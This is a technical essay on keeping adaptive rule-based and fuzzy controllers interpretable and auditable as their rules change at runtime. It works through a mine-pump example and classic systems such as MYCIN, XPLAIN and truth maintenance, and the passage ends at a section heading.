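# Keeping rule-based controllers interpretable and auditable while they adapt at runtime

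## What an adaptive rule-based controller is and what its rules can explain

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action. Examples include a thermostat and the software that decides where a lift stops. A rule-based controller chooses its actions using rules that a person can read. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, and an order or priority determines which rule applies when two conditions hold at once. Rules remain central in safety-critical work because they make behaviour observable at runtime and open to formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that the system keeps some property (Rehan, Adriano and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*).

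Some controllers change while in use, which is called runtime adaptation. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes a self-adaptive system as one that modifies its own behaviour at runtime to cope with changes in its context and requirements, with as little human intervention as possible. The standard design puts an outer loop around the inner loop that reads sensors and acts. The outer loop monitors the inner one, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at every step (MAPE-K for short). When that store contains the controller's rules, the outer loop can change the controller by editing them.

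### The mine pump

A pump in a coal mine is a small example of all this, and researchers have used it as a test case for four decades. The example comes from *CONIC* (1983), a paper on distributed control software by Kramer, Magee and colleagues, whose project was funded by the UK's National Coal Board. Water collects in a sump at the bottom of the shaft. The pump starts when the water reaches a high mark and stops when it drops to a low mark. But the pump must be off whenever the percentage of methane in the air exceeds a safety limit, because running it then could cause an explosion.

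Later work by Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the problem to three yes-or-no variables: whether the water is high, whether methane is present, and whether the pump is on. It expresses the pump's requirements as two environment assumptions, which state how the surroundings behave, and two guarantees, which are properties the controller must maintain as long as the assumptions hold. In the formulas, $G$ means "at every step", $X$ "at the next step" and $Y$ "at the previous step".

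| | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | If the water is high, the pump is on at the next step | $G(\text{highwater} \rightarrow X\,\text{pump})$ |
| Guarantee 2 | If methane is present, the pump is off at the next step | $G(\text{methane} \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump})$ |
| Assumption 1 | After two steps of pumping in a row, the water is not high | $G((Y\,\text{pump} \wedge \text{pump}) \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{highwater})$ |
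| Assumption 2 | High water and methane never occur together | $G(\neg\text{highwater} \vee \neg\text{methane})$ |

A three-line controller meets these requirements: if there is methane, turn the pump off; if the water is high, turn the pump on; otherwise, turn the pump off.

Two yes-or-no inputs give four possible situations. With high water alone, the pump must run. With methane alone, it must stop. With neither, the guarantees require nothing, so the third line's "off" is a choice. With both, guarantee 1 requires the pump to run and guarantee 2 requires it to stop, so no controller can satisfy both. Assumption 2 rules out this fourth case. The paper makes this assumption "for simplicity", although methane can be present when the sump is full. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes the general hazard that designers may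 pick assumptions because they make a controller possible, and not because they describe the place where it will work.

If the assumption fails, the requirements don't define what the controller should do. Its three lines are also ambiguous. If they are a priority list, only the first line that applies takes effect, so methane keeps the pump off and the mine may flood. If they are ordinary program statements, the second line runs after the first and overwrites it, so the pump runs despite the methane. While assumption 2 holds, both readings produce the same behaviour, so no test could distinguish them. Georgescu and colleagues ran the fixed controller in a simulated mine where high water and methane could coincide. It never broke guarantee 1 but did break guarantee 2, which fits the second reading.

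### Four depths of adaptation

The shallowest thing that can change is the controller's internal state. The 1983 pump already has some. Suppose the sump is half full, between the two marks. The pump may be on or off, depending on which mark the water touched last, so the present sensor readings don't determine the action. One bit of memory $d$, for "draining", is enough:

$$d_{t+1} = \text{high}_t \vee (d_t \wedge \neg\text{low}_t)$$

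with the pump running whenever $d$ is true and there is no methane. Nobody has edited a rule here, and many engineers would hesitate to call this adaptation at all. It matters because an explanation that cites only the current inputs is already incomplete: the pump is on *because the water reached the high mark at 02:40 and has not yet fallen to the low one*. Kramer and colleagues made part of this memory visible. Their pump controller answers a status request from the surface with one of five states, and two of the names, "lowstop" and "methanestop", give the reason for the stop along with the fact of it.

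Adaptation can also change the numbers the rules depend on, such as the methane limit. In the simulated mine of Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, the water counts as high at 10 units, and the pump removes 6 units per step. If an adaptation routine lowers the threshold to 8, the pump starts earlier. The formula for guarantee 1 stays the same because the threshold is part of the definition of "highwater", so a reviewer who compares yesterday's rules with today's will find no difference. *DCSYNTH* (2019), a paper on generating controllers from requirements, makes such numbers explicit by giving its version of the pump named parameters. One, $w$, is the longest run of cycles for which the water may stay high, so changing it alters what the controller guarantees. Another, $\epsilon$, is the number of cycles of pumping after which high water should have cleared, so changing it alters what the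 controller assumes about the mine.

Adaptation can also change the rules themselves. An edit adds, removes, alters or reorders rules. In the pump example, moving the high-water rule above the methane rule in a priority list reverses the outcome in the fourth situation, even though the wording of every rule stays the same. Repairing the rules after assumption 2 has failed is also an edit. Some systems replace the whole list at once. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a manager decides at each episode whether to keep the current rule list, switch to another from its library, generate a new one, or defer the episode.

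The deepest change is to the vocabulary of the rules. Electricity in the simulated mine has a low and a high price, and a controller could save money by pumping early while power is cheap. Rules that use only "highwater", "methane" and "pump" cannot express that. A person or program has to introduce a new word, such as "cheap", and define it by a threshold on the price. The reader then has to learn a definition as well as a rule, and the number of possible rule sets grows quickly. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs and one on/off output, there are $2^{2^n}$ different controllers without memory, so adding "cheap" to the original two inputs raises the number from 16 to 256. A review that covered every situation under the old vocabulary covers at most half of those under the new one, because each old situation has split in two.

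### Three questions about one decision

Suppose the night shift finds the sump full and the pump standing still, and somebody asks why.

A trace explanation identifies the rules and inputs that produced a decision. For example, the methane sensor read above the limit at 03:10, so the rule "if there is methane, turn the pump off" applied. The classic example of a program that gives such explanations is MYCIN, a 1970s system that advised doctors on infectious diseases. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it worked. Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the goal it was pursuing and the rule that connected the question to that goal. Typing HOW showed the rules that had established a given fact. If the doctor had supplied the fact, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question. Both commands used a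 history tree in which each node was a goal. Under each goal, MYCIN recorded the rules it had tried, whether each had succeeded, and why any had failed.

Scott and colleagues say that printing a rule is enough of an explanation only if its contents adequately show why the program acted, and often they don't. For example, one of MYCIN's rules used three laboratory findings and the fact that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital to conclude that there was strong evidence for one family of bacteria. The printed rule did not explain why it mattered whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

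A person might also ask why the rule exists. The answer is its justification, which is the goals, assumptions and evidence that make it the right rule to have. For the pump, this includes the risk of explosion and the belief that methane and high water won't occur together. If they did, stopping the pump might flood the mine. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel show with an example how little of this the formulas contain. They take two candidate repairs of a specification with variables $a$, $b$ and $c$. One keeps the requirement that $a$ leads to $c$, and the other keeps the requirement that $b$ leads to not-$c$. There is no logical reason to prefer either one. Then they reveal that $a$ is high water, $b$ is methane and $c$ is the pump, and the second repair is clearly the better choice because it prevents an explosion and the first does not. The specification doesn't contain the knowledge needed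 to make this choice, so they would pass both candidates to a person who knows the domain.

The third question is about the rule's provenance, which covers who or what wrote it, when, in response to which observations, and which tests it passed. An engineer could have written a rule before installation, or a repair program could have written an identically worded one at 02:15, after a sensor reading contradicted an assumption.

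With a static rule set, the controller needs to supply only the trace, because the mine's design file answers the last two questions. The file holds the hazard analysis, the engineer's name and the test results, and it still describes the running rules on Friday because they have not changed since they were installed on Monday. The mine itself may change so that a rule's justification no longer holds, but the file still records the original justification.

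For an adaptive controller, the design file is not enough. Suppose the methane limit moves from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent on Tuesday. On Wednesday the trace reads "methane below the limit, water high, pump on". This is true, but the hazard analysis was about a limit of 1.0 per cent. Anyone checking whether 1.2 per cent is safe needs the evidence behind Tuesday's change, which the design file cannot contain because it was written earlier. The trace is also harder to interpret, because "the limit" refers to different numbers on different days. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that an adaptive system's settings change over time, so an operator without logs of the adaptation cannot tell which setting produced a given output.

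This problem gets worse when someone asks about a decision long after it was made. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) distinguishes real-time explanation, which a system gives as it acts, from forensic explanation, which analyses past events such as a complicated failure. The night shift can get a real-time explanation from the rules now in force. But by the time investigators need a forensic explanation six weeks later, the controller may have replaced those rules many times.

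### Readable is not the same as auditable

People often confuse interpretability with auditability. Interpretability is how well a person can use the controller's rules to understand it and predict what it will do. Auditability is how well a third party can establish afterwards what the controller did, under which rules, and who or what changed those rules.

A controller can be auditable without being interpretable. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues also trained a neural network with two layers of 64 units to run the pump. If its operators store every sensor reading, every version of the network's weights and every command, an auditor can rerun any night and show which weights turned the pump on at 03:10. But no one could have predicted that command by reading the weights. It is easier to find a controller that is interpretable but not auditable, such as a three-line pump program that technicians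 edit in place without keeping old versions. Anyone can work out what the program will do tonight, but they can't prove what it would have done last Thursday.

Some systems fall between these because they keep good records that the people who need them can't use. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control in Distributed Systems* (2025) describes software that judges whether each use of personal data is lawful under European rules and can permanently record the exact rules behind every judgement. According to the paper, the information about the reasoning is probably too technical for legal experts in practice. So interpretability depends on the reader as well as the rules. It also depends on the number of rules. As Rehan and colleagues observe, a minor change to a large rule set can force many revisions to whatever depends on it, and a person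 who understands each rule separately may still fail to see what an edit will do.

A coal mine's controller has to change as the mine does, even though a fixed controller would be simplest for auditors. New coal faces open, old ones run out, and new machines arrive. Kramer and colleagues considered it impractical to stop the whole control system for a small modification, because the system performs critical safety functions, so they wanted to modify it while it ran, "in a safe and controlled way". Leaving a pump controller unchanged does not make it safer if it relies on assumption 2 and that assumption no longer holds in the mine. Yet every edit that improves performance also makes something out of date: an operator's idea of when the pump starts, an explanation already on file, or a reviewer's approval of a version that is no longer running.

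How much goes out of date depends partly on what the reviewer approved. *OOM-RL II* (2026), which studies how far financial results can help diagnose faults in a continually changing system, distinguishes claims about a frozen instance from claims about an adaptive procedure, and holds that each needs its own record of exactly what it refers to. Adaptation that follows rules set in advance can continue under one record, but an ad-hoc rule change starts a new one. If the pump's reviewer approved only the single limit of 1.0 per cent, Tuesday's change would void the approval. If the reviewer instead approved a procedure that moves the limit between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent based on stated evidence, the approval would still hold after Tuesday's change. That approval would require the reviewer to be satisfied that the pump is safe at every limit in the range and that the procedure will stay inside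 it.

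## How a rule stays readable after its justification is gone

Approving a rule means accepting an argument for it, and that argument is usually kept in a design file or remembered by whoever wrote the rule. If the argument stops being true, the rule still looks the same, fires on the same inputs and leaves the same trace. MYCIN's builders ran into this problem when one of them tried to teach from its rules.

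### What MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach MYCIN's knowledge to medical students. Several formal evaluations had found that MYCIN diagnosed infections well, and its WHY and HOW commands already printed its rules. But Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that it came as a complete surprise how little those printed rules helped students.

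His simplest example is a rule about an antibiotic: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The rule mentions neither fact. A doctor who knows them also knows when to break the rule, because stained teeth won't kill the patient and the infection might. (In Clancey's later recollection the age limit is 7. A reader who has only the rule can't tell which number is right.)

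Clancey calls this kind of missing reason *support*. He also found that the rules left out *structure*, the categories that organise the subject, and *strategy*, the plan for when to tackle each question. MYCIN's knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategy was present only implicitly, in the conditions of individual rules. The rule linking alcoholism to meningitis has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The rule lists them all in the same form, but only the last is evidence about which bacterium is responsible. The first three make the program settle broad questions before narrow ones, since MYCIN works through conditions in order. The age condition stops it asking about a child's drinking. Someone tidying up the rule could delete that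 condition, see every adult diagnosis come out as before, and not learn its purpose until the program asked that question about a child.

The order of whole rules, however, was arbitrary. MYCIN tried them by number, so a student who wondered why it considered one disease before another would find no reason beyond the numbering.

People who had not written MYCIN's rules found them hard to modify. When Clancey rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, a system that states its strategy and its disease categories separately, he needed many hours with the original rule writers to work out what they had written. The meanings of words had also drifted. "Significant" had come to cover both evidence of infection and a culture free of contamination. The rules that used the word became vaguer, although MYCIN still gave correct answers.

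Clancey also describes a case in which the facts behind a rule changed. Doctors associated one form of meningitis with travel to California's San Joaquin Valley. Then freak winds carried the organism to the San Francisco Bay area, and the disease appeared in people who had not made the trip. A doctor can fit this into a general picture of how infections spread, but a rule that uses travel as a stand-in for exposure stops working while looking as sound as before. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe the same problem beyond MYCIN, in a class of programs whose explicit knowledge often comes without any statement of its limits.

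The simplest remedy is to store a note beside the rule. Each rule in Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype (*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*) has a slot for a short text justification. Such a note could have recorded that the two drugs in MYCIN's rule for treating serious *Pseudomonas* infections reinforce each other, which the rule omits. But Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that programmers can change code without changing the text that explains it, so the two are hard to keep consistent. Such mismatches would be routine in a controller that edits its own rules while running.

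Clancey at first saw a recorded reason as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead calls it a design rationale, which should cite what was wrong with the previous version in light of how people had used it. As circumstances change, people can come up with any number of rationales for or against the same rule, so a recorded reason doesn't prove that the rule is right. But a reviewer can use it to see what the rule's writers were relying on and check whether that still holds.

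### Storing the argument for a rule

The Dipmeter Advisor, a program from the oil-services company Schlumberger, inferred geological structures from the tilt of the rock layers along a borehole. One of its rules classified a normal fault as "late" if the readings above it showed a "red pattern", produced by distorted rock, that was less than 50 feet long.

The number 50 looks arbitrary until one sees the argument that Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) set out in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*. By the time of a late fault the surrounding rock has compacted, so the fault distorts only a thin band, less than 13 feet thick. The band tilts at less than 75 degrees. A borehole cuts through it at a slant, which makes the band look longer than it is thick:

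$$\text{length along the borehole} = \frac{\text{thickness}}{\cos(\text{tilt})} < \frac{13}{\cos 75^\circ} \approx 50 \text{ feet}$$

Both figures are statistics from the Gulf Coast. The rule omits "in the Gulf Coast" because that condition rarely failed and its failures did little damage, but the justification includes it. The omission could matter elsewhere. At a tilt of 80 degrees, the same 13-foot band would be about 75 feet long in the borehole, and the rule would miss it.

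The justification that Smith and colleagues store goes deeper than a trace because it includes the beliefs that led to a rule. Each belief is labeled as true by definition, taken from geological theory, statistical, or assumed by default. Each link between beliefs records which kind of error in the supporting belief would cause which kind of error in the belief it supports.

In one example, the program reports a normal fault and a geologist corrects it to a late one. The trace shows that the rule didn't fire because the red pattern was longer than 50 feet, so its condition was too strict. The Critic, a component of the program, then searches downwards for the cause. It skips anything true by definition and considers errors in the geological theory only if nothing else can explain the failure. It also rules out beliefs whose errors could not have had this effect, which at one point cuts five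 candidates to two. Two possible causes remain after the search. Either the 13-foot value is too low or the 75-degree value is. If the fault is a rare exception, it may be best to leave the rule alone and update the statistics. If the assumption fails often, the limit should be raised.

This does much more than a comment beside a rule can, but it takes much more work. The authors built the justification for this one rule by hand, and it has about 65 supporting beliefs. They concede that asking specialists for many such structures could be a serious burden, although they had a prototype that generated rules and justifications together. They also admit that the rule isn't strictly correct even when its justification is intact, and they call such rules "convenient falsehoods". A correct version would require the angle of the fault and the state of the borehole, and geologists rarely have that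 information.

### Withdrawing a belief

Smith and colleagues built on truth maintenance, a technique Jon Doyle published in 1979 for updating a program's beliefs as its reasons for them change. A belief is labeled *in* if the program currently has a valid reason to hold it and *out* if it has none, which is weaker than believing the opposite. Each justification supports one belief and lists which other beliefs must be in and which must be out. Because a justification can require a belief to be out, a program can hold an assumption by default as long as nothing on record contradicts it.

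For example, suppose the pump uses the version of its controller in which the high-water line takes precedence. Its designers might have recorded the following beliefs.

| Belief | Reasons on record |
|---|---|
| A: High water and methane never occur together | Holds by default while C is out |
| C: The sensors have shown both at once | A sensor record |
| S: Pumping is safe whenever the water is high | A is in, and only methane makes pumping dangerous |
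| H: "If the water is high, turn the pump on" is a sound rule | S is in, and standing water floods the mine |
| M: "If there is methane, turn the pump off" is a sound rule | Either: pumping in methane risks an explosion, and A is in, so stopping can't cause a flood. Or: pumping in methane risks an explosion, and an explosion is worse than a flood |

At 03:10 both sensors read high, and the record brings C in. Belief A's only justification required C to be out, so A goes out. The program then collects every belief whose current support depends on A, here S, H and M. It suspends all their labels before re-examining any of them, because otherwise two beliefs could keep supporting each other in a circle. Then it rechecks the recorded justifications. S has no justification apart from A, so it goes out, and H goes out with it. M has a second justification that doesn't mention A, so it comes back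 in. If the designers had marked some combination of beliefs as a contradiction and that combination had come in, the program would also have traced it back to the underlying assumptions and retracted one of them.

The high-water rule still has the wording it had at 03:09. The controller still follows it and runs the pump when methane is present, and the trace "water high, pump on" is still accurate. Truth maintenance changes only the label on H, so an engineer or a repair program has to write the better rule.

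The labels are no more reliable than the record. If nobody had recorded that an explosion is worse than a flood, the program would also have withdrawn its support from the methane rule and raised an alarm about it, although it is the one rule everybody trusts. If nobody had linked S to A, the program would not have raised an alarm about the high-water rule.

### Exceptions that keep their case

Ripple-down rules require much less from people. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen developed them from work on maintaining a medical expert system in Sydney. They thought that experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the case at hand and on what the experts are arguing against. Clancey reached a similar view in 1993, when he suggested tools that would ground design rationales in a library of cases.

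Under this scheme, when a rule gives the wrong answer, the expert leaves it unchanged and attaches an exception, which is considered only when that rule applies. The program shows the expert how the new case differs from the one stored with the old rule, and the expert must choose a condition that is true of the new case and false of the old one. The program then stores the new case with the exception as the reason it was added.

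In the mine, the rule "high water: on" might be stored with a case from Monday, when the water was high and the air was clear. On Tuesday at 03:10, the water is high but there is methane, and the supervisor rejects the answer "on". The program lists methane as a difference between the two cases, the supervisor picks it, and the rule gains the exception "methane: off". Monday's case still gives "on" because it had no methane.

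This takes little extra work, since the controller already has its sensor readings. But a case records only when somebody needed an exception and omits the reason. Suppose electricity was also cheap on Monday and expensive on Tuesday. The two cases then differ in tariff as well as methane, and a hurried supervisor could pick the tariff as the condition for the exception. The controller would still give the right answer in both stored cases, but it would run the pump in methane the first time high water and gas coincided on a night when electricity was cheap.

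### Writing the program from its reasons

Swartout addressed the problem at the point when a program is written. He tested his approach on a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. The old version could translate its code into English. A doctor who wanted to know how it handled calcium would learn that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when the level was above 10, but not why calcium mattered. The programmer had needed that knowledge to write the code, but the code could run without it. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

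His system, XPLAIN, generates the advice program from two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* holds facts. For example, high calcium, low potassium and digitalis all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can cause a dangerous rhythm. The *domain principles* are general methods, such as checking for any finding that makes a drug more dangerous and reducing the dose if that finding is present.

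XPLAIN starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and splits it into smaller goals. When it reaches "anticipate toxicity", it searches the model for findings that fit the principle. It finds high calcium and low potassium, and adds a check for each to the program. It continues until every goal is a basic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and saves the tree of goals and the facts it matched. When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN uses the tree to explain that low potassium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect on the heart, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low.

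XPLAIN's program writer generates the code and its justification in the same step, so the two stay consistent as long as every change goes through the program writer. If a technician edits the finished code by hand, the justification is no longer tied to what the code does. And if a fact in the model is wrong, XPLAIN will produce a wrong rule with a justification that looks sound.

Swartout also did not address one kind of confusion. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and fellows use the old program, and one of them hesitated over whether the patient's kidney function was "stable" because it was abnormal but not changing. To resolve this, a system would need a model of what the user takes the word to mean, which XPLAIN doesn't have.

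### What a new first rule does to the rules below it

The discussion so far attaches reasons to individual rules, but in a priority list, what a rule does also depends on the rules above it. If the methane rule is above the high-water rule, the high-water rule never applies when there is methane, so its justification no longer has to assume that methane and high water never coincide. The justification now depends partly on the methane rule staying above the high-water rule, and designers are unlikely to write that down.

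Suppose the pump follows an ordered list of rules, and the first one that matches applies: if there is methane, turn off; if the water is high, turn on; otherwise, turn off. To save on electricity, someone adds a new first rule that turns the pump off when the tariff is high. The three yes-or-no inputs give eight possible states, and the new rule replaces whichever rule used to apply in the four with a high tariff.

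| Rule | States it decided before | States it decides now |
|---|---|---|
| High tariff: off | (not in the list) | 4 |
| Methane: off | 4 | 2 |
| High water: on | 2 | 1 |
| Otherwise: off | 2 | 1 |

The text of the high-water rule has not changed, but the rule now controls the pump in half as many states as before. When water is high, air is clean and power is expensive, the pump used to run and now stays off. This breaks the guarantee that high water starts the pump.

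The tariff rule changes what the pump does in only one state, when the water and the tariff are high and there is no methane. But it changes the logged explanation in all four high-tariff states, including three in which the pump was already off. The new explanation can itself cause harm. Suppose methane is present and both the water and the tariff are high. The log used to record methane as the reason for the stop, much as the pump of Kramer and colleagues reported "methanestop" to the surface. Now it records the price of electricity. A night-shift operator who sees the water rising and decides that the mine can afford the bill may start the pump by hand while methane is present.

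Sileno, Boer and Van Engers, in *A Constructivist Approach to Rule Bases*, describe a trade-off between two ways of writing rules. Adding a rule to a priority list is easy, but nobody can work out the practical consequences without looking at the whole list. If every rule instead states its full conditions, order no longer matters and a person can read each rule separately, but adding a rule means revising the others. Their procedure for converting a priority list into rules with full conditions compares each rule with every higher-priority rule and, where the conclusions conflict, adds the negation of the higher rule's condition. For the pump, "high water: on" becomes "high water, no methane, no high tariff: on", so anyone can see the damage in the rule itself, which no longer turns the pump on at high water if the tariff is high.

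The procedure leaves the methane rule as it was, since "methane: off" and "high tariff: off" don't conflict. That is the right choice for someone who cares about what the pump does. For explanations it misses something, because the methane rule has lost two of its four states to a rule with a different reason. To track explanations, one has to subtract every higher rule, whatever its conclusion. If $C_i$ is the written condition of rule $i$, counting from the top, then its *effective condition* is

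$$E_i = C_i \wedge \neg (C_1 \vee C_2 \vee \dots \vee C_{i-1})$$

which is true in exactly those states where rule $i$ makes the decision.

### A test for edits

An edit can invalidate an explanation by changing a rule or by changing the set of states in which another rule determines the controller's action. This suggests a three-step test.

1. Compute the effective condition of every rule before and after the edit.
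2. List the edited rule and every rule whose effective condition has changed.
3. For each rule on that list, check that its recorded supports are still true, and that they justify its action in every state where it now decides.

If they all pass, the edit preserves the explanations, in the sense that the recorded reasons still fit what the rules do. On Clancey's later view of justifications, a pass can show only that fit, not that the reasons were good.

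The tariff edit puts all four rules on the list. The new rule's support is that waiting for cheaper power saves money and does no harm. That is false when the water is high and the air is clean, so the rule fails in one of its four states. The high-water rule's support would be something like "the pump runs whenever the water is high and pumping is safe, so the mine doesn't flood". The edit has made that false, so this rule also fails, though its wording hasn't changed. The methane rule passes if its support covers only the risk of explosion, but fails if the designers also wrote that staff on the surface learn about methane from the pump's status.

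Moving the tariff rule below the high-water rule eliminates the failures. The tariff rule would then determine the pump's setting in only one state, with clean air, low water and expensive power, and the pump was already off in that state, so the rule would have no effect. In any position, it can save money only by leaving high water in the sump.

The test as it stands would miss two kinds of change. A new methane limit doesn't change any formula, so the test has to expand the definitions down to the sensor readings. And when methane and high water first occur together, no edit triggers the test, so withdrawing a belief also has to trigger it for every rule that depends on that belief. Truth maintenance keeps track of these dependencies.

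A computer can do the first two steps. Listing every state takes $2^k$ checks for $k$ yes-or-no inputs, which is 8 for the pump, about a million for 20 inputs, and about a trillion for 40. For larger lists, a satisfiability solver can look for a state in which the old and new lists pick different rules. The solver searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, often without checking every state, though the worst case is still exponential. Inserting a rule affects only the rules below it, so an edit near the bottom takes little work to check, while an edit at the top can affect the whole list.

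The third step takes the most work because people have to do much of it. A program can confirm that the air is clean in every state where the high-water rule decides, but not that waiting for cheaper power does no harm. If each rule in a list of 100 had as many supporting beliefs as the late-fault rule, a new first line could require reviewing 6,500 beliefs. Skipping those that are true by definition, as the Critic does, would shorten the work. An index from each belief to the rules that depend on it would also shorten it.

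All of this assumes that someone recorded the supports. A rule with no recorded supports has none that can fail, so a careless version of the test would always pass it. That version would have approved any edit to MYCIN's original rules. The test should return "unknown" for such a rule, and someone then has to reconstruct the reasons, as Clancey did over many hours with the original authors. The result is a present-day rationale that may differ from what the authors had in mind, and the record should show that it was added later.

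Even careful authors leave out assumptions they have never thought to doubt. MYCIN's developers probably would not have thought to record the belief that an organism stays in its valley. The pump's designers had more help noticing their assumption, because no controller could meet both of their guarantees until someone wrote it down.

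## Fuzzy controllers that retune and restructure their rules

A pump controller's rules might use words such as "high water", with a number defining each word. In a fuzzy controller, a learning algorithm can change those numbers after every sensor reading without changing the wording of the rules. It can also add and delete rules.

### How several rules produce one output

A fuzzy set is a category with gradual edges. Its membership function gives each reading a number between 0 (outside the set) and 1 (fully inside it). A common choice is a bell-shaped curve with centre $c$ and width $\sigma$:

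$$\mu(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose the mine's ventilation fan has two rules: if the air is warm, run at 30 per cent; if the air is hot, run at 80 per cent. "Warm" has its centre at 22 degrees and "hot" at 28, and both have a width of 2. At 24 degrees the air is warm to degree 0.61 and hot to degree 0.14. Both rules apply, with no priority between them, and the controller averages their outputs using the memberships as weights:

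$$\frac{0.61 \times 30 + 0.14 \times 80}{0.61 + 0.14} \approx 39 \text{ per cent}$$

If a rule has several conditions, the controller usually multiplies their memberships to get the rule's firing strength, and uses that as the weight. *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems* (Ojha, Abraham and Snášel, 2019) distinguishes two main types of rule. A Mamdani rule outputs another fuzzy set, such as "fast", which is easier to interpret. A Takagi-Sugeno rule calculates its output from the inputs with a formula, which is more accurate. The fan's fixed percentages are the simplest formulas of this kind.

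A trace explanation for such a controller lists each rule's share of the total weight. At 24 degrees, for example, the warm rule has 82 per cent and the hot rule 18 per cent. Every rule has some share in every state, however small, so moving one fuzzy set changes the shares of all the other rules. In a priority list, an edit matters only in the states where a different rule now decides.

### Learning from one reading at a time

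*From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide, 2025) distinguishes adaptive controllers, which adjust the parameters of a fixed structure, from evolving ones, which also change the structure. Evolving systems use each reading at most once, according to the survey *Evolving Fuzzy and Neuro-Fuzzy Approaches in Clustering, Regression, Identification, and Classification* (Škrjanc, Iglesias and colleagues, 2019). This saves memory, but nobody can check later what changed a rule unless a separate log keeps the readings.

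The first thing to update is the rules' outputs. The usual method is weighted recursive least squares, which keeps a running best fit without storing old data. Gu, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Self-Organizing PID Approach for Controlling Mobile Robot Locomotion*, use this version for each rule:

$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \frac{\lambda\,\Theta x x^{T} \Theta}{1 + \lambda\, x^{T}\Theta x}, \qquad a \leftarrow a + \lambda\,\Theta x\,(u^{*} - a^{T}x)$$

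Here $x$ holds the inputs and a constant 1, $a$ holds the coefficients of the rule's output formula, and $\lambda$ is the rule's share of the total firing strength. The bracket is the gap between a target output $u^{*}$ and the rule's output. The matrix $\Theta$ sets the size of the correction and shrinks as evidence accumulates. For a fan rule with a constant output, $x$ is 1 and $\Theta$ is a single number. If $\Theta$ starts at 10, the value Gu and colleagues use, and $\lambda$ is 1 each time, the first reading closes 91 per cent of the current gap, the second 48 per cent and the fiftieth 2 per cent.

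A forecasting program can wait for the outcome and use it as its target, but a controller has no later measurement of which fan speed would have been best. Gu and colleagues use a second fuzzy model to supply the controller's target, and that model learns from the commands the controller issued.

Next, the algorithm moves the fuzzy sets. It usually assigns the reading to the nearest set and shifts that set's centre to the mean of all its readings so far. Many systems also update its width from the spread of those readings.

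### When "warm" moves to 25 degrees

Suppose an engineer fixes "hot" at 28 degrees but lets "warm" follow the running mean of all readings, so that it tracks the mine's usual temperature. The first 50 readings average 22. Then a new machine starts up nearby and the next 50 readings are all 28. The centre of "warm" is now

$$\frac{50 \times 22 + 50 \times 28}{100} = 25 \text{ degrees}$$

The two curves cross halfway between their centres. Both memberships at the crossing were $\exp(-3^2/8) = 0.32$ when the centres were 6 degrees apart, and are $\exp(-1.5^2/8) = 0.75$ now that the centres are 3 degrees apart. Air at 26.5 degrees is 0.75 warm and 0.75 hot, so the two words no longer distinguish warm air from hot air.

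The fan's behaviour changes too. At 28 degrees it used to run at 79 per cent and now runs at 68, although neither the hot rule nor the definition of "hot" has changed. The warm rule now has more weight at that temperature and pulls the average down. Old log entries become misleading, as they did with the moving methane limit. Last week "air warm" meant about 22 degrees, which now has a membership of only 0.32 in "warm".

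If the routine also learned the width from these readings, the width would grow from 2 to about 3.3. Then 28 degrees, the centre of "hot", would have a membership of 0.66 in "warm".

An algorithm that assigns each reading to the nearest set would have avoided this, since the readings at 28 would have gone to "hot". But it can still fail if the temperature rises gradually. Fifty readings at 24.5 degrees are nearer to "warm" and move its centre to 23.25, which raises the boundary between the sets from 25 to about 25.6. Readings between those two values would previously have counted as "hot" but now count as "warm".

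How far a word's centre moves also depends on how long the controller has been running. After 10,000 readings at 22 degrees, the same 50 readings at 28 would move the centre by only 0.03 degrees. Designers often add a forgetting factor, which gives recent readings more weight, so that a long-running controller can still follow a changing process. Škrjanc and colleagues report that forgetting improved accuracy significantly on several real data sets with gradual changes, but it also means that the centres never settle.

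A word can even have several meanings at the same time. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026) describes a grid method in which all rules share the same sets for each input, so "warm" has one definition everywhere. This requires a rule for every combination of sets. Three sets on each of five inputs give 243 rules, and some may never fire. Clustering instead creates rules only where there are data, but each rule has its own sets, so ten rules can define "warm" in ten different ways.

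### Adding, merging and removing rules

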